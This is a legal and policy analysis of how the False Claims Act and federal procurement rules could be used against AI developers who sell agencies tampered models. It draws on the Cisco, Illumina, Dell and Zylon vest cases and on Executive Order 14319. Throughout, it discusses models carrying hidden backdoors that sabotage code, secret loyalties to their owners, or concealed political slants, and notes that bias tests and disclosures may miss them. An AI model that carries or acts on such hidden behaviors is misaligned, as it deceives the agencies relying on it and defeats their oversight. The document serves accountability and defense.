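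Fifteen states and the District of Columbia contended in their settlement agreement with Cisco that the company knew of the flaws by May 2008, five months before Glenn found them. Cisco released a "Best Practices Guide" in February 2009 and maintains that the guide dealt with the flaws, but it published no security advisory until July 2013. The North Carolina Department of Justice reported that the joint investigation found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to break into a system.

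The states called claims for payment for the software false only up to the date of the advisory. They therefore objected to Cisco's silence about the flaw, and on this view a supplier can honestly sell flawed software if it tells buyers about the flaw. At trial, a court would have had to decide whether the 2009 guide's advice on good practice counted as disclosing a defect.

The states did not identify a particular lie that Cisco had told them, but Glenn's allegations went further. He alleged that Cisco advertised the software as meeting the needs of security professionals, and that many customers paid for a premium service that promised to tell them about known security problems. If this is true, Cisco's silence was misleading in a fairly ordinary sense, because those customers had paid to be told about such problems. Glenn also argued that the software violated security standards binding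 on federal agencies, and that a security product that weakens security is worthless.

About $2.6 million of the settlement went to the federal government and up to $6 million to the states, according to Dinsmore's *First False Claims Act Settlement Over Flawed Cybersecurity Could Be a Harbinger*. Glenn's share of the state money was at least $872,000, and Reuters (2019) put his total at more than $1 million. Reuters called the settlement the first payout in a False Claims Act case over a failure to meet cybersecurity standards. It came eight years after Glenn sued. For the first two of those years, while his complaint was under seal, Cisco had not published its advisory. A whistleblower suit can punish concealment but may be a slow way to warn a product's users.

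### Illumina's gene sequencers

Illumina's case covered ten models of laboratory instrument sold between February 2016 and September 2023. The buyers included the Army, the Navy, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The flaws were in two programs on the machines, Local Run Manager and Universal Copy Service. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned about the first in 2022, and CISA and the Food and Drug Administration warned about the second in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker could have taken over Local Run Manager remotely without logging in.

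Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had managed its products already on the market, filed the suit in September 2023. According to Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Illumina Settles False Claims Act Case*, she alleged that the company knew of flaws before it launched the products and disclosed some of them only in 2022, nearly a year after a third party had notified it.

The government's own account, in the Department of Justice's settlement agreement, concerns the way Illumina ran its business more than any particular flaw. It contended that Illumina had knowingly:

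- left security out of the design, development, installation and later monitoring of its software
- given too little support to the people and systems responsible for product security
- failed to fix design features that created vulnerabilities
- falsely represented that the software met cybersecurity standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

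Illumina denied all of this. It paid $9.8 million plus interest. Of the $9.8 million, $4.3 million was restitution, so the total was about 2.3 times what the government treated as its loss. Lenore received $1.9 million, or roughly 19 percent of the settlement. She and the company settled her personal claims separately. The government kept its right to pursue individuals, bring criminal charges and exclude the company from contracts.

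### How an invoice can be false without a break-in

The Act penalizes false requests for money, and a supplier requests money when it bills the agency. A false bill stays false whatever happens to the product afterward. If a company knowingly sells an agency fire extinguishers that don't work, it has cheated the agency even if the building never catches fire. The government applied the same reasoning to Illumina, contending that its claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred."

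The two cases differ in what made the claims false. The states' case against Cisco rested on a specific flaw that the company knew about and did not disclose. The weakness of that case is that all complicated software has flaws, and nobody expects a supplier to list every one when it submits an invoice. The case against Illumina rested partly on statements about standards, which are either true or false, and partly on the claim that the company's security program was inadequate, which is much more a matter of opinion.

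The Illumina theory could be useful against an AI developer when nobody can prove who planted a backdoor. Suppose a developer tells an agency that it follows a recognized security standard, while its managers know that almost any employee can alter the training data without leaving a trace. If the standard forbids such access, the statement is false even if the culprit is never found. The government would still have to show that the managers knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true.

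Both companies may have had a defense. If agencies kept buying the products with knowledge of the flaws, Cisco and Illumina could have argued that the flaws were not material. Government lawyers had Glenn's complaint two years before Cisco's advisory, and the claims against Illumina cover a period that extends past CISA's first public warning. Both companies settled without testing this defense in court, so no judge decided whether the theory behind the claims was sound, and other courts are free to reject it.

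### The Dell ruling

In *Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation*, federal judge Thomas Hogan (2020) dismissed a whistleblower suit based on a fairly similar theory. Phillip Adams, a computer expert, said that Dell had sold agencies hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computers with an undisclosed "Hardware Trojan." Despite the name, he was describing leftover functions, such as a chip's ability to control a floppy disk drive that the computers no longer had. Adams alleged that an attacker could exploit these functions to lock the government out of its own computers.

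Hogan accepted that Adams had plausibly alleged a false certification. Adams said Dell had to supply products free from defects, and he alleged a defect, which was enough at that early stage. His suit failed on other grounds:

- Adams also brought a separate claim that Dell had made a false statement to get paid, but he did not identify a single statement by Dell.
- Adams relied on federal security policies to show that the flaw was material. Hogan answered that those policies do not require defect-free products. They tell agencies to limit vulnerabilities and fix the ones they find, and Dell could satisfy them by helping with repairs. Adams had not alleged that Dell's contracts required compliance with those policies anyway.
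- Adams said he had found the flaw "against all odds" using methods he had invented. Hogan saw no reason to infer that Dell's employees must have known about it too.

Hogan also noted that agencies kept buying the computers after Adams told Justice Department lawyers about the flaw. He would not assume every agency knew what those lawyers knew, but he thought the continued purchases were some evidence against materiality. In 2022 he refused to let Adams revise the complaint because the new version had much the same problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Whistleblower Unable to Revive Hardware Vulnerability Suit*.

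The ruling doesn't show that Glenn or Lenore would have lost. Both could point to warnings raised within the company or sent to it, and Lenore alleged false statements about standards. The ruling also doesn't bind other trial courts. The article *We Knew This Day* describes a 2019 case in which a California federal court let a former cybersecurity director's suit against the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne go ahead, despite substantial evidence that the government had known of the alleged failings and kept paying. That suit, however, concerned compliance with cybersecurity rules, not a flaw in a product Aerojet had sold. In *Cybersecurity and Government Contracting False Claims Act Considerations* (2021), the law firm Covington expected materiality to remain a significant hurdle.

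### Cyber-fraud enforcement since 2021

The Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021, two years after the Cisco settlement, to use the Act against contractors that fall short on security. The department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments* reports that recoveries from these cases more than tripled in both fiscal year 2024 and fiscal year 2025.

Most of these cases concern the security of a contractor's own computers, not of the products it sells. Health Net Federal Services, which ran a health benefits program for military families, paid $11.2 million over allegations that it had falsely certified its security and ignored warnings from auditors. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 after the government alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense work had not run antivirus software. Of the five cybersecurity settlements that the department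 chose to describe for fiscal year 2025, only Illumina's was about a flaw in a product. The government therefore has less experience than that growth suggests with cases about flawed products, which is the kind of case a tampered model would present.

Companies have continued to settle cybersecurity cases with the government. In December 2025 a machining company settled a suit by its former quality control manager, which alleged that it had failed to protect technical drawings of parts it supplied to defense contractors (Mayer Brown, 2026). Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over the cybersecurity terms of a Defense Department contract (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). In November 2026 the aerospace contractor ILC Dover settled for $13 million, which the whistleblower's lawyers call a record for a cybersecurity case. Its parent company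 said that it had resolved the problems before settling and that it admitted no liability (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

In January 2026, Brenna Jenny, who oversees the Justice Department's False Claims Act work, said that cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations," as quoted in Mondaq's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the Act against a dormant backdoor, because the government would not need to wait for the backdoor to do damage. It would still need to show a misrepresentation, however, and judges have had few chances to examine the department's view because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells observes, the department rarely takes these cases to court.

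### The secure-software attestation

For a few years the government had a standard way to get suppliers to make such a statement. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers got into several federal agencies by putting malicious code in an update of widely used software. The White House Office of Management and Budget responded by telling agencies, in memoranda M-22-18 and M-23-16, to obtain a signed form from a software producer before using certain products. On the form, the producer attested that it followed secure development practices, such as building the software in a protected environment and checking it for vulnerabilities.

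The office withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Vought (2026) rescinded both earlier memoranda in M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling their demands "unproven and burdensome" and objecting that they overlooked insecure hardware. Each agency must now set its own policy to match its risks, so a supplier can no longer assume that every agency will ask for the attestation. An agency may still use the old form, and it may require suppliers by contract to provide a list of the software's components on request.

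A signed statement helps a fraud case most in proving falsity. Adams could not point to anything Dell had said, but a false attestation would have given him a signed, dated document. If the agency relied on the attestation in deciding to buy, it could also support a claim that the supplier won the contract by fraud. A signed statement can also help prove knowledge. MORSECORP, a defense contractor, gave the government an inaccurate score for its own security. A consultant then told it that the score was wrong, and according to the government the company did not promptly correct it. With documents showing both the score and the consultant's finding, investigators had much less need to guess what the company believed.

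The attestation would have been of limited use against a hidden behavior because it described how a company made its software, not what the software did. A supplier with excellent security against outsiders might still have a chief executive who orders staff to train a secret loyalty into a model, and parts of the form might or might not be false as a result. A simple promise that the supplier had not trained the model to do anything undisclosed would be more useful to an agency.

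Still, without the requirement, an agency that doesn't ask for its own statement may have to rely on what an invoice implies, which is harder to prove. The withdrawal may also weaken cases about forms that suppliers signed earlier. A defendant could quote the White House's description of the paperwork as burdensome and argue that no sensible official would have refused payment over it. The government could reply that it cared about secure software all along and changed its mind only about the form. The government's argument seems better, but the memorandum makes it harder to win.

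### A flaw left in place and a behavior put in on purpose

All commercial software has some flaws, and federal policy allows for this. That policy helped Dell, since a company that fixes vulnerabilities as they appear is following it. It is hard to see how the same argument would excuse a deliberate backdoor, because a policy of reducing vulnerabilities does not imply that agencies would pay a supplier to add one. The distinction did not arise in Adams's case because he did not claim that Dell had designed the old chip functions to harm anyone.

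Deliberate tampering also removes one of the gaps in Adams's case. A seller is less likely to know about a flaw that is harder to find, but at least one person always knows about a planted behavior. It can still be hard to connect that person to the sale. Hogan followed an appeals court ruling that a plaintiff cannot combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the company. If an engineer knows about the backdoor but has never seen the contract, and a sales manager knows the contract but not the backdoor, the company may not have acted knowingly. One employee who knew about both would be enough, and evidence that the company was reckless might be too. The easiest case would be against an executive who ordered the tampering and also approved the sale.

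That evidence would probably be harder to find than it was in the Cisco and Illumina cases. People who find an ordinary flaw have good reason to report it, and their reports tend to leave a written record. Glenn wrote to Cisco's security team, and Lenore alleged that an outsider had notified Illumina. But an engineer who notices a colleague's backdoor in an AI model may have only an odd batch of training data to show an investigator.

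## Zylon body armor and the contract remedies for a concealed defect

American police officers and federal agents once wore bulletproof vests made with Zylon, a synthetic fiber that weakened in heat and humidity. The government alleged that companies in the supply chain knew about the weakness and kept selling the fiber, the fabric and the vests. The Justice Department (2022) reports that its False Claims Act settlements over Zylon totaled more than $136 million. During more than a decade of litigation, judges ruled on what the contract had promised and how much a defective product costs the government. The Cisco and Illumina cases settled without answering either question.

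Toyobo, a Japanese company, was the only maker of Zylon. Second Chance, in Michigan, made vests from it. Honeywell turned it into a material called Z Shield, which it sold to another vest maker, Armor Holdings. Neither Toyobo nor Honeywell sold vests to the government, so they were in much the same position as an AI developer whose model reaches an agency through a reseller.

### What the companies knew and what they disclosed

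In *United States v. Honeywell International, Inc.* (2020), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the evidence against Honeywell. In July 2000, a Honeywell scientist wrote that sweat and rain were the biggest threat to Z Shield. A year later DSM, the Dutch company that made Z Shield for Honeywell, sent the industry a letter marked "URGENT URGENT URGENT," warning that using the material in vests was not justified. Honeywell suspended sales and began its own tests.

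Many of these tests measured V-50, the speed at which half the bullets fired at a piece of armor get through. By December 2002 Honeywell knew that Z Shield lost about 15% of its V-50 after a year at 40°C (104°F) and 70% humidity. It had also tested a year-old used vest from Florida, and four shots had gone through. Toyobo had similar evidence. Its internal tests in 2001 and 2002 pointed to acid left in the fiber as a likely cause, according to Midpage's *United States Ex Rel. Westrick v. Second Chance Body Armor, Inc* (2017), but the company played down the problem in its letters to the industry.

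Honeywell gave Armor Holdings a large amount of test data before resuming sales in March 2002. But on a call about those data, its lead scientist emphasized a prediction, which assumed no elevated humidity, that Z Shield would lose only 1% over five years at 40°C. Notes from a January 2003 company meeting record a plan to "show the data but don't draw conclusions." That fall Honeywell prepared a technical bulletin that reported that Z Shield had lost no performance in three years in a warehouse but omitted the 15% loss.

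Honeywell also met government representatives five times between 2002 and 2004. Honeywell says it told them that heat and humidity degraded Z Shield, and that it repeatedly offered to share data. The government says it never received any data and that Honeywell made the problem sound unrealistic. The officials don't look especially diligent either. When Honeywell offered in January 2004 to visit and share its results, a government researcher replied that his side was "absolutely maxed out."

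A defendant who tells officials the relevant facts may not have "knowingly" caused a false claim. Friedman left it to a jury to decide whether Honeywell had disclosed enough. An AI supplier could face the same dispute if it knew of a backdoor and warned an agency only that its model "may produce insecure code in rare conditions."

In August 2005 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, found that more than half of the used Zylon vests it tested could not stop the bullets they were certified to stop, and it removed all Zylon vests from its approved list. A federal program that reimbursed local police for part of the cost of vests kept paying for Zylon vests ordered before then, and Honeywell argued that these payments showed the defect had not mattered to the government. Friedman disagreed, because the program had refused new orders from the day the findings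 were announced and its administrator explained that it honored the old ones out of fairness to the police. An agency that has to keep a tampered model running for a few months could give a similar explanation for continuing to pay if it stops buying more licenses.

### What the vest contract promised

Five years earlier, in *United States ex rel. Westrick v. Second Chance Body Armor Inc* (2015), Judge Richard Roberts of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had ruled on the vests that Second Chance and others sold to federal agencies. The vests came with a five-year warranty, and the government argued that Second Chance billed falsely when it sold vests it knew would not last that long.

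Roberts rejected this argument for vests sold before 2002. The warranty promised only that Second Chance would repair or replace a vest that became defective, not that every vest would last, and a product isn't defective merely because it wears out sooner than the buyer expected. The government also relied on industry custom and on what the National Institute of Justice expected of certified vests, but Roberts found that the contract included neither.

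Part of the claim survived because the frequently asked questions in Second Chance's catalog guaranteed that its vests would stay within 6% of their original V-50 for five years. In 2002 Second Chance attached the catalog to a contract change, which made the guarantee a term of the contract. A jury would have had to decide whether it was a promise of durability or just an explanation of when the company would replace a vest.

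The distinction between a defective product and one that wears out early would not help the supplier of a backdoored model, because the backdoor is present at delivery. The rest of the ruling is less favorable to agencies, since a court may refuse to read the AI industry's norms or a government institute's expectations into a contract that does not mention hidden behaviors. But developers publish a great deal about how their models behave, and an agency that attaches those documents to the contract may turn them into promises, as happened with the catalog.

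Roberts also found no evidence that the government had relied on Toyobo's allegedly manipulated data. The official who negotiated the contract had testified that she based changes to it on price, not science. Friedman, who took over the case, later let this part go to a jury after another official swore that her agency would have sent the damaging test results to experts if it had seen them. Reliance would have been easier to prove if the agency had asked for the results before buying. An agency buying a model could ask in writing who can alter the training data, and say that the answer will affect its decision.

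Toyobo argued that it could not have induced a contract by fraud because it had no contract with the government. Roberts rejected that too. He quoted *Marcus v. Hess*, a bid-rigging case in which the Supreme Court said the Act reaches anyone who "knowingly assisted" in causing the government to pay claims grounded in fraud. A developer that sells only through resellers can therefore be liable under the Act if the government proves the developer's knowledge and the link to the payment.

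### How much a defective product costs the government

If the product was worthless, the government lost everything it paid. If it had some value, the loss is the difference between what it would have been worth as promised and what it was actually worth.

Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a coding assistant that would have been worth exactly that without its backdoor:

- If the tampered assistant was worth nothing, the damages are $10 million, which the Act triples to $30 million.
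- If it was still worth $6 million to the agency, the damages are $4 million, tripled to $12 million.
- If the agency has already recovered $4 million of this, a court subtracts that sum after tripling, so $8 million remains. If the court subtracted first, the supplier would owe nothing more in damages.

The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, explained the choice between these measures in a case about SAIC, a contractor that had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without disclosing its conflicts of interest. The trial judge had told the jury to ignore any value SAIC's work had. The appeals court held that this instruction was wrong and that the government can recover the full price only if it proves that it received no value.

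SAIC had argued that it owed no damages because it had delivered all the work and officials had praised it. The court rejected this as well. The Commission had paid for advice free from potential bias, so a jury could find that even technically excellent advice was worth less because of the conflicts. This ruling is the closest precedent for a model with a secret loyalty. The supplier will surely point out any good policy briefings the model writes, and there may be many, but an agency that paid for impartial analysis did not get it. The argument is much stronger if the contract requires impartiality, as SAIC's did.

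The Justice Department has tried to avoid the second measure when a supplier won the contract by fraud. It has argued that the government should recover everything it paid, because it would never have signed the contract if it had known the truth (Federal Bar Association, 2012). Courts have accepted this argument for some grants, which buy nothing for the government itself, but have been less willing to accept it when the government received something useful. In 2020 another appeals court, the First Circuit, refused to use the full price even as a starting point, and a whistleblower who had offered no other evidence of loss recovered no damages (Arnold & Porter, *Thrill of Victory and Agony of Calculating Damages*, 2020). Civil penalties are still available in such a case, because they do not depend on damages.

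How much a backdoored model is worth is open to argument. The supplier would point to all the correct code the model wrote. The government could reply that nobody would knowingly pay for a model with a backdoor, and that someone now has to check all that code. In the vest litigation, the government argued that officers could not trust any remaining vest, because the only way to find a dangerous one was to shoot at it, which destroyed it. Testing doesn't destroy a model, but an agency that finds one backdoor has no reliable way to rule out a second. That seems a good reason to treat the whole product as worthless, at least for sensitive work. The argument is weaker for a model with a slight political lean that an agency used to format spreadsheets.

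### Who paid, and who got credit for it

Aaron Westrick, a former police officer who worked for Second Chance, filed the first whistleblower suit in February 2004. Toyobo settled in 2018 for $66 million, of which Westrick received $5,775,000, according to the Justice Department's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*. The government had already collected a similar sum from 16 others, including weavers, trading companies and five individuals. One of them, Itochu, imported the fiber for Toyobo and paid $6.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *Maker of Defective Bulletproof Vests Repays $6.75 Million for False Claims*. Second Chance's founder, Richard Davis, later settled by giving up his interest in $1.2 million of frozen assets and paying $125,000, an amount based on his ability to pay, according to the Justice Department's *Former Second Chance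 Body Armor President Settles False Claims Act Case*. None of these settlements established liability.

Honeywell benefited from refusing to settle. The government sought about $34.9 million, which was triple the $11,483,216 it had paid for Z Shield vests after DSM's warning, plus $472,625 for earlier purchases. By Honeywell's calculation, other companies had already paid about $36 million in settlements for the same vests. Friedman accepted that calculation but ruled that Honeywell should still pay a share of the damages in proportion to its fault. On August 30, 2022, the D.C. Circuit reversed him (Covington's *D.C. Circuit's Honeywell Decision Adopts Pro Tanto Rule for Settlement Credit* (2022)). It held that Honeywell was entitled to a dollar of credit for every dollar the others had paid for the same loss, which reduced its damages to zero.

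Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Holds Defendants Are Entitled To Offset Damages* traces the ruling to the principle that defendants who cause a single loss are each liable for all of it. Under that principle, the government can collect the full amount from any of them, but only once. The Justice Department had warned that the rule would unfairly let Honeywell escape responsibility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honeywell's Damages Success May Be Hard for Others to Repeat* (2022). Honeywell settled two months later for $3.35 million.

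The same thing could happen with a tampered model, because several companies may stand between an AI developer and an agency. If a defense contractor recklessly ignored signs of a backdoor and settled for a large sum, the developer that planted it might later owe little or nothing in damages. The government would do better to pursue the developer first.

### The rewritten procurement rules

The government can also use its ordinary contract rights, most of which do not require proof of fraud. These rights come mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases, which the government has been rewriting since President Trump ordered an overhaul in April 2025. Agencies have adopted the new text through class deviations, which are authorized departures from the published rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. At the General Services Administration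 (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, the new parts on commercial products and on contractors' qualifications took effect on November 3, 2025. *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (2026), by GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, amended them again in April.

Contracting officers can generally decide whether to update existing contracts, so two agencies using the same model may have different terms. The standard remedies are much older than the overhaul, and a recent contract may word them differently.

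The April 2026 amendment was written with the False Claims Act in mind. It forbids contractors to engage in what the government calls racially discriminatory diversity activities, but its structure would also suit a ban on hidden behaviors in AI. The contractor agrees that compliance is "material to the Government's payment decisions," which helps prove materiality, the hardest element of a fraud case, although under *Escobar* such a label does not decide the question. The contractor must also put the same terms into subcontracts at every tier, which lawyers call flowdown, and report subcontractor violations that it knew about or could reasonably have known about. If there is a violation, the government can cancel the contract and exclude the contractor from future ones. GSA has also drafted a clause specifically for language models, with its own remedies.

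Flowdown is important because an agency can enforce most contract rights only against the company that signed the contract. If the agency bought a model through a reseller, the reseller signed the contract, and it probably knows nothing about how the developer trained the model.

### Warranties and acceptance

The standard terms for commercial purchases have long included an implied warranty that a product is merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. The agency has to prove that the product was unfit, but not that anyone knew, so the warranty is useful when a rogue engineer acted alone and the company did not know. A coding assistant that sabotages government code is plainly unfit for writing it. Unfitness is harder to prove for a briefing tool with a secret loyalty, unless the contract describes the tool's purpose as impartial analysis.

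The same standard terms usually exclude consequential damages, such as the cost of cleaning up a hacked network, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The supplier might owe a repaired model or some of the price, but not the cost of the harm the defect caused. A reseller would owe the same even if it was blameless, and could then try to recover the money from the developer under their own agreement. The agency could claim directly against the developer only if the developer had made its own promise to the agency, perhaps in the software license.

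Acceptance can end some of these rights. Under the traditional clause for supplies, the government can't reject a product after accepting it, except for latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance and that a reasonable inspection would not have found, which closely describes a backdoor. To prove a latent defect, the government doesn't have to show that anyone intended to deceive it. To prove fraud, it must show that the supplier deliberately misled it about something important and that it relied on the misrepresentation. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is, roughly, an error so serious that no responsible contractor would have made it, and it requires no proof of intent.

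Under the commercial terms, the agency has to act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect, or should have discovered it, and before the product's condition has substantially changed for a reason other than the defect. This could cause trouble for agencies that train a purchased model further on their own documents, since the supplier may argue that the agency changed the product or even introduced the behavior itself. Keeping an untouched copy of the model would help. If the agency uses a model over the internet, the developer may replace it every few months, and a later version may contain a backdoor that the first did not. The contract should therefore treat each new version as a separate delivery.

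These rights, too, are against the seller. An agency that revokes its acceptance of a reseller's product gets its remedy from the reseller.

### Termination and forfeiture

An agency can terminate a commercial contract for cause if the contractor defaults or fails to comply with the contract's terms. If the contractor challenges the termination, the government has to prove the default. It does not have to prove fraud, but it must identify a term the contractor broke, which is difficult if the contract does not mention hidden behaviors. If a court finds that a termination for cause was improper, it generally treats it as a termination for convenience, which requires no proof of fault, but the government then pays for the work already done.

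When a developer sells through a reseller, termination affects the developer only indirectly, by cutting off its sales. The agency can cancel the order for the tampered model and keep its orders for the reseller's other products. The developer keeps the money it has already received unless the reseller or the government sues to recover it.

Forfeiture applies when a contractor sues the government for money. Suppose an agency discovers a secret loyalty and stops paying, and the developer sues for $5 million in unpaid invoices. Under a statute that applies in the Court of Federal Claims, a contractor that commits fraud in proving or stating its claim loses the whole claim, including any honest part. The government must show by clear and convincing evidence that the contractor knew the claim was false and intended to deceive, which is harder than proving recklessness under the False Claims Act.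 Forfeiture also does little against a developer that sells through a reseller, because the developer normally has no claim against the government to lose, and an innocent reseller has committed no fraud.

The government can also sue a developer with which it has no contract for unjust enrichment, a common-law claim to recover money that a defendant has no right to keep. It included this claim in its 2008 suit against Honeywell. Recovery is limited to what the defendant gained and is not tripled.

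### The duty to report fraud

Since November 2008, contractors have had to tell the government when they have credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation connected with one of their contracts, as Mondaq's *DC Circuit's Civil False Claims Act Decision Provides Clarity for Government Contractors* notes. The duty also covers certain federal crimes, including fraud and bribery. The standard clause applies to contracts above a set size and length, and contractors must include it in large enough subcontracts. Separately, officials can exclude a contractor of any size if one of its senior managers knowingly failed to report such evidence.

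This duty has a gap because it covers fraud but not tampering as such. If a developer's security team finds a backdoor that one engineer planted without anyone else knowing, the company may reasonably conclude that its past invoices were not knowingly false and that it has nothing to report. But once its managers know about the backdoor, the next invoice they send without mentioning it could be a violation.

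A developer that sells through a reseller has this duty only if their agreement passes it on. The developer might argue that it is an ordinary commercial supplier, not a subcontractor, particularly if it signed one distribution agreement covering every customer. The reseller would still have to report credible evidence against the developer, but it is unlikely to have any. As a condition of buying the model, an agency could require the developer to promise to report tampering to it directly.

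### Suspension and debarment

Debarment excludes a company or person from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. It is meant to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, not to punish them. An official may debar a contractor after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, or without either if a preponderance of the evidence shows serious misconduct. Suspension is a temporary exclusion during an investigation. Under the current text, an official may suspend a contractor "suspected, upon adequate evidence," of one of the listed causes.

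This remedy does reach a developer that sells through a reseller, because officials can exclude companies that supply government contractors as well as those that hold contracts themselves. But the government could still receive some of the developer's products, because the standard clause that stops contractors from giving subcontracts to debarred companies has traditionally exempted commercial off-the-shelf products, and a model that anyone can buy might qualify. GSA's overhaul updated this clause, so a contracting officer would need to check the version in the contract.

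Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so it is hard for an agency to threaten debarment credibly. If thousands of its employees depend on one company's model, excluding that company may hurt the agency more than the supplier. Under procurement rules, debarment does not automatically end existing contracts, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. A large developer could reasonably expect such an exception.

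Officials can answer this by debarring an individual, such as the engineer who planted a backdoor or the executive who ordered it, or by limiting a debarment to particular divisions or products. Either threat is much more believable than a threat to exclude the whole company. An executive who can't take part in government business is a real problem for a company that wants to keep its contracts, and the risk of debarment gives other executives a personal reason to refuse to go along with a backdoor.

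Debarring a division works less well for an AI developer than for a conglomerate that makes both jet engines and thermostats. An AI developer may sell the same model to everyone, so debarring its government sales office would not affect the people who trained the model. Debarring the team that trained it would come close to excluding the whole company. Debarring a junior engineer would not deter much, because the engineer can find another job in private industry. Officials often agree not to debar a company if it accepts outside monitoring and replaces the managers responsible. This may be the most realistic outcome for a developer that the government can't do without, though it did not work well with Practice Fusion. The Pentagon has a separate power to exclude suppliers that it considers a supply-chain risk.

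## Executive Order 14319 and the White House memoranda on buying AI

Since July 2025 the White House has told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and to write those requirements into their contracts. Its stated target was "woke" AI rather than sabotage, but the rules could provide a written promise about how the product behaves, which many earlier fraud cases lacked. They would help most against a concealed political slant, less against a loyalty to a company's owner, and least against a backdoor in a coding assistant.

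### The order and the three memoranda

On April 3, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. They replaced memoranda from the previous administration, according to the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Public Citizen writes in *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) that M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks, and that M-25-22 applies the same standards to purchases. Hickok writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that M-25-22 also requires independent evaluation of the AI that agencies buy.

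President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 that July. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), criticizes one model for changing the race or sex of historical figures in images, and another for saying a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It requires agency heads to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles." The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. To meet the ideological neutrality principle, a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favor an ideology.

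The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order and took 141. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to put the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. It also sets out what suppliers should disclose and how contracts should link those disclosures to payment.

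### A political slant, a loyal model and sabotaged code

Under the order's neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user." A supplier can meet the duty to be open about such judgments by disclosing the model's specifications, its evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The ban is therefore mainly on concealment, and a developer that openly sells an assistant with a conservative or progressive outlook has a defense it would lose by hiding that outlook.

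The ban fits a hidden political slant well. Suppose a developer deliberately trains a model to describe one party's tax plans a little more kindly in every briefing. The judgment is intentional and partisan, and the official reading the briefing cannot see it. If the contract includes the ban, the supplier has broken a specific term, which is what a claim of implied false certification needs. The government would still have to prove intent, since a model can pick up the same slant from its training data by accident. The ban is less certain to cover a slant toward a foreign government's interests. Praising that government's political system is probably ideological, but quietly recommending equipment made by its companies may not be.

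The ban fits a loyalty to the developer's owner less well. If a model softens a draft rule that would cost its maker money, the edit serves the maker's interests but is hard to call partisan or ideological. If the owner has strong political opinions and the developer trains the model to repeat them, the ban covers the opinions but not the rest of the loyalty. The truth-seeking principle covers part of what the ban misses. For example, a model that leaves an embarrassing complaint out of a summary has not responded objectively to a request for information. But a suggested edit to a rule is not a factual answer, so the supplier could argue that neither principle applies to it.

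A coding assistant that sabotages government software could still satisfy the neutrality principle, because a security flaw is not ideological. The truth-seeking principle covers prompts "seeking factual information or analysis," and a request to write a login page is not obviously either. The government's strongest argument under this principle might arise if an employee asked the assistant to check the code and it falsely replied that the code was secure. M-26-04 gives this argument a little support, because it says that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality to a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The budget office evidently did not think the principles applied only to politics. An agency buying a coding assistant would still be much better protected by a clause that forbids undisclosed functions.

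### What suppliers disclose

For every language model it wants to buy, an agency must ask the supplier for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses from inappropriate ones
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer typically summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

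An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about:

- training and operation, including system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing for bias, any training done abroad, and changes made to comply with state or foreign rules
- the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, and its scores on tests of accuracy and honesty
- controls for the buyer, such as tools for comparing models and features that make a model cite its sources
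- changes that a supplier made to another company's model.

The bias tests could expose a consistent political slant. In a prompt-pair test, an evaluator asks the same question twice, changing only the political side (by swapping the parties' names, for example), and compares the answers. The comparison tools might help expose a secret loyalty. If an agency gave the same draft rule to models from three companies and only one kept suggesting edits that helped its maker, someone might notice. Reading the system prompt would reveal a loyalty written into it, but not one trained into the model.

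None of these disclosures is likely to expose a backdoor. An ordinary bias test will not include the trigger, and people who don't know about the backdoor can't mention it on a model card. Neither list covers who can change the training data or whether the developer delivers the same model it tested, which an agency worried about tampering would want to know first. Under M-26-04, extra requests should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles, so a contracting officer who asked about sabotage might need to rely on security rules instead.

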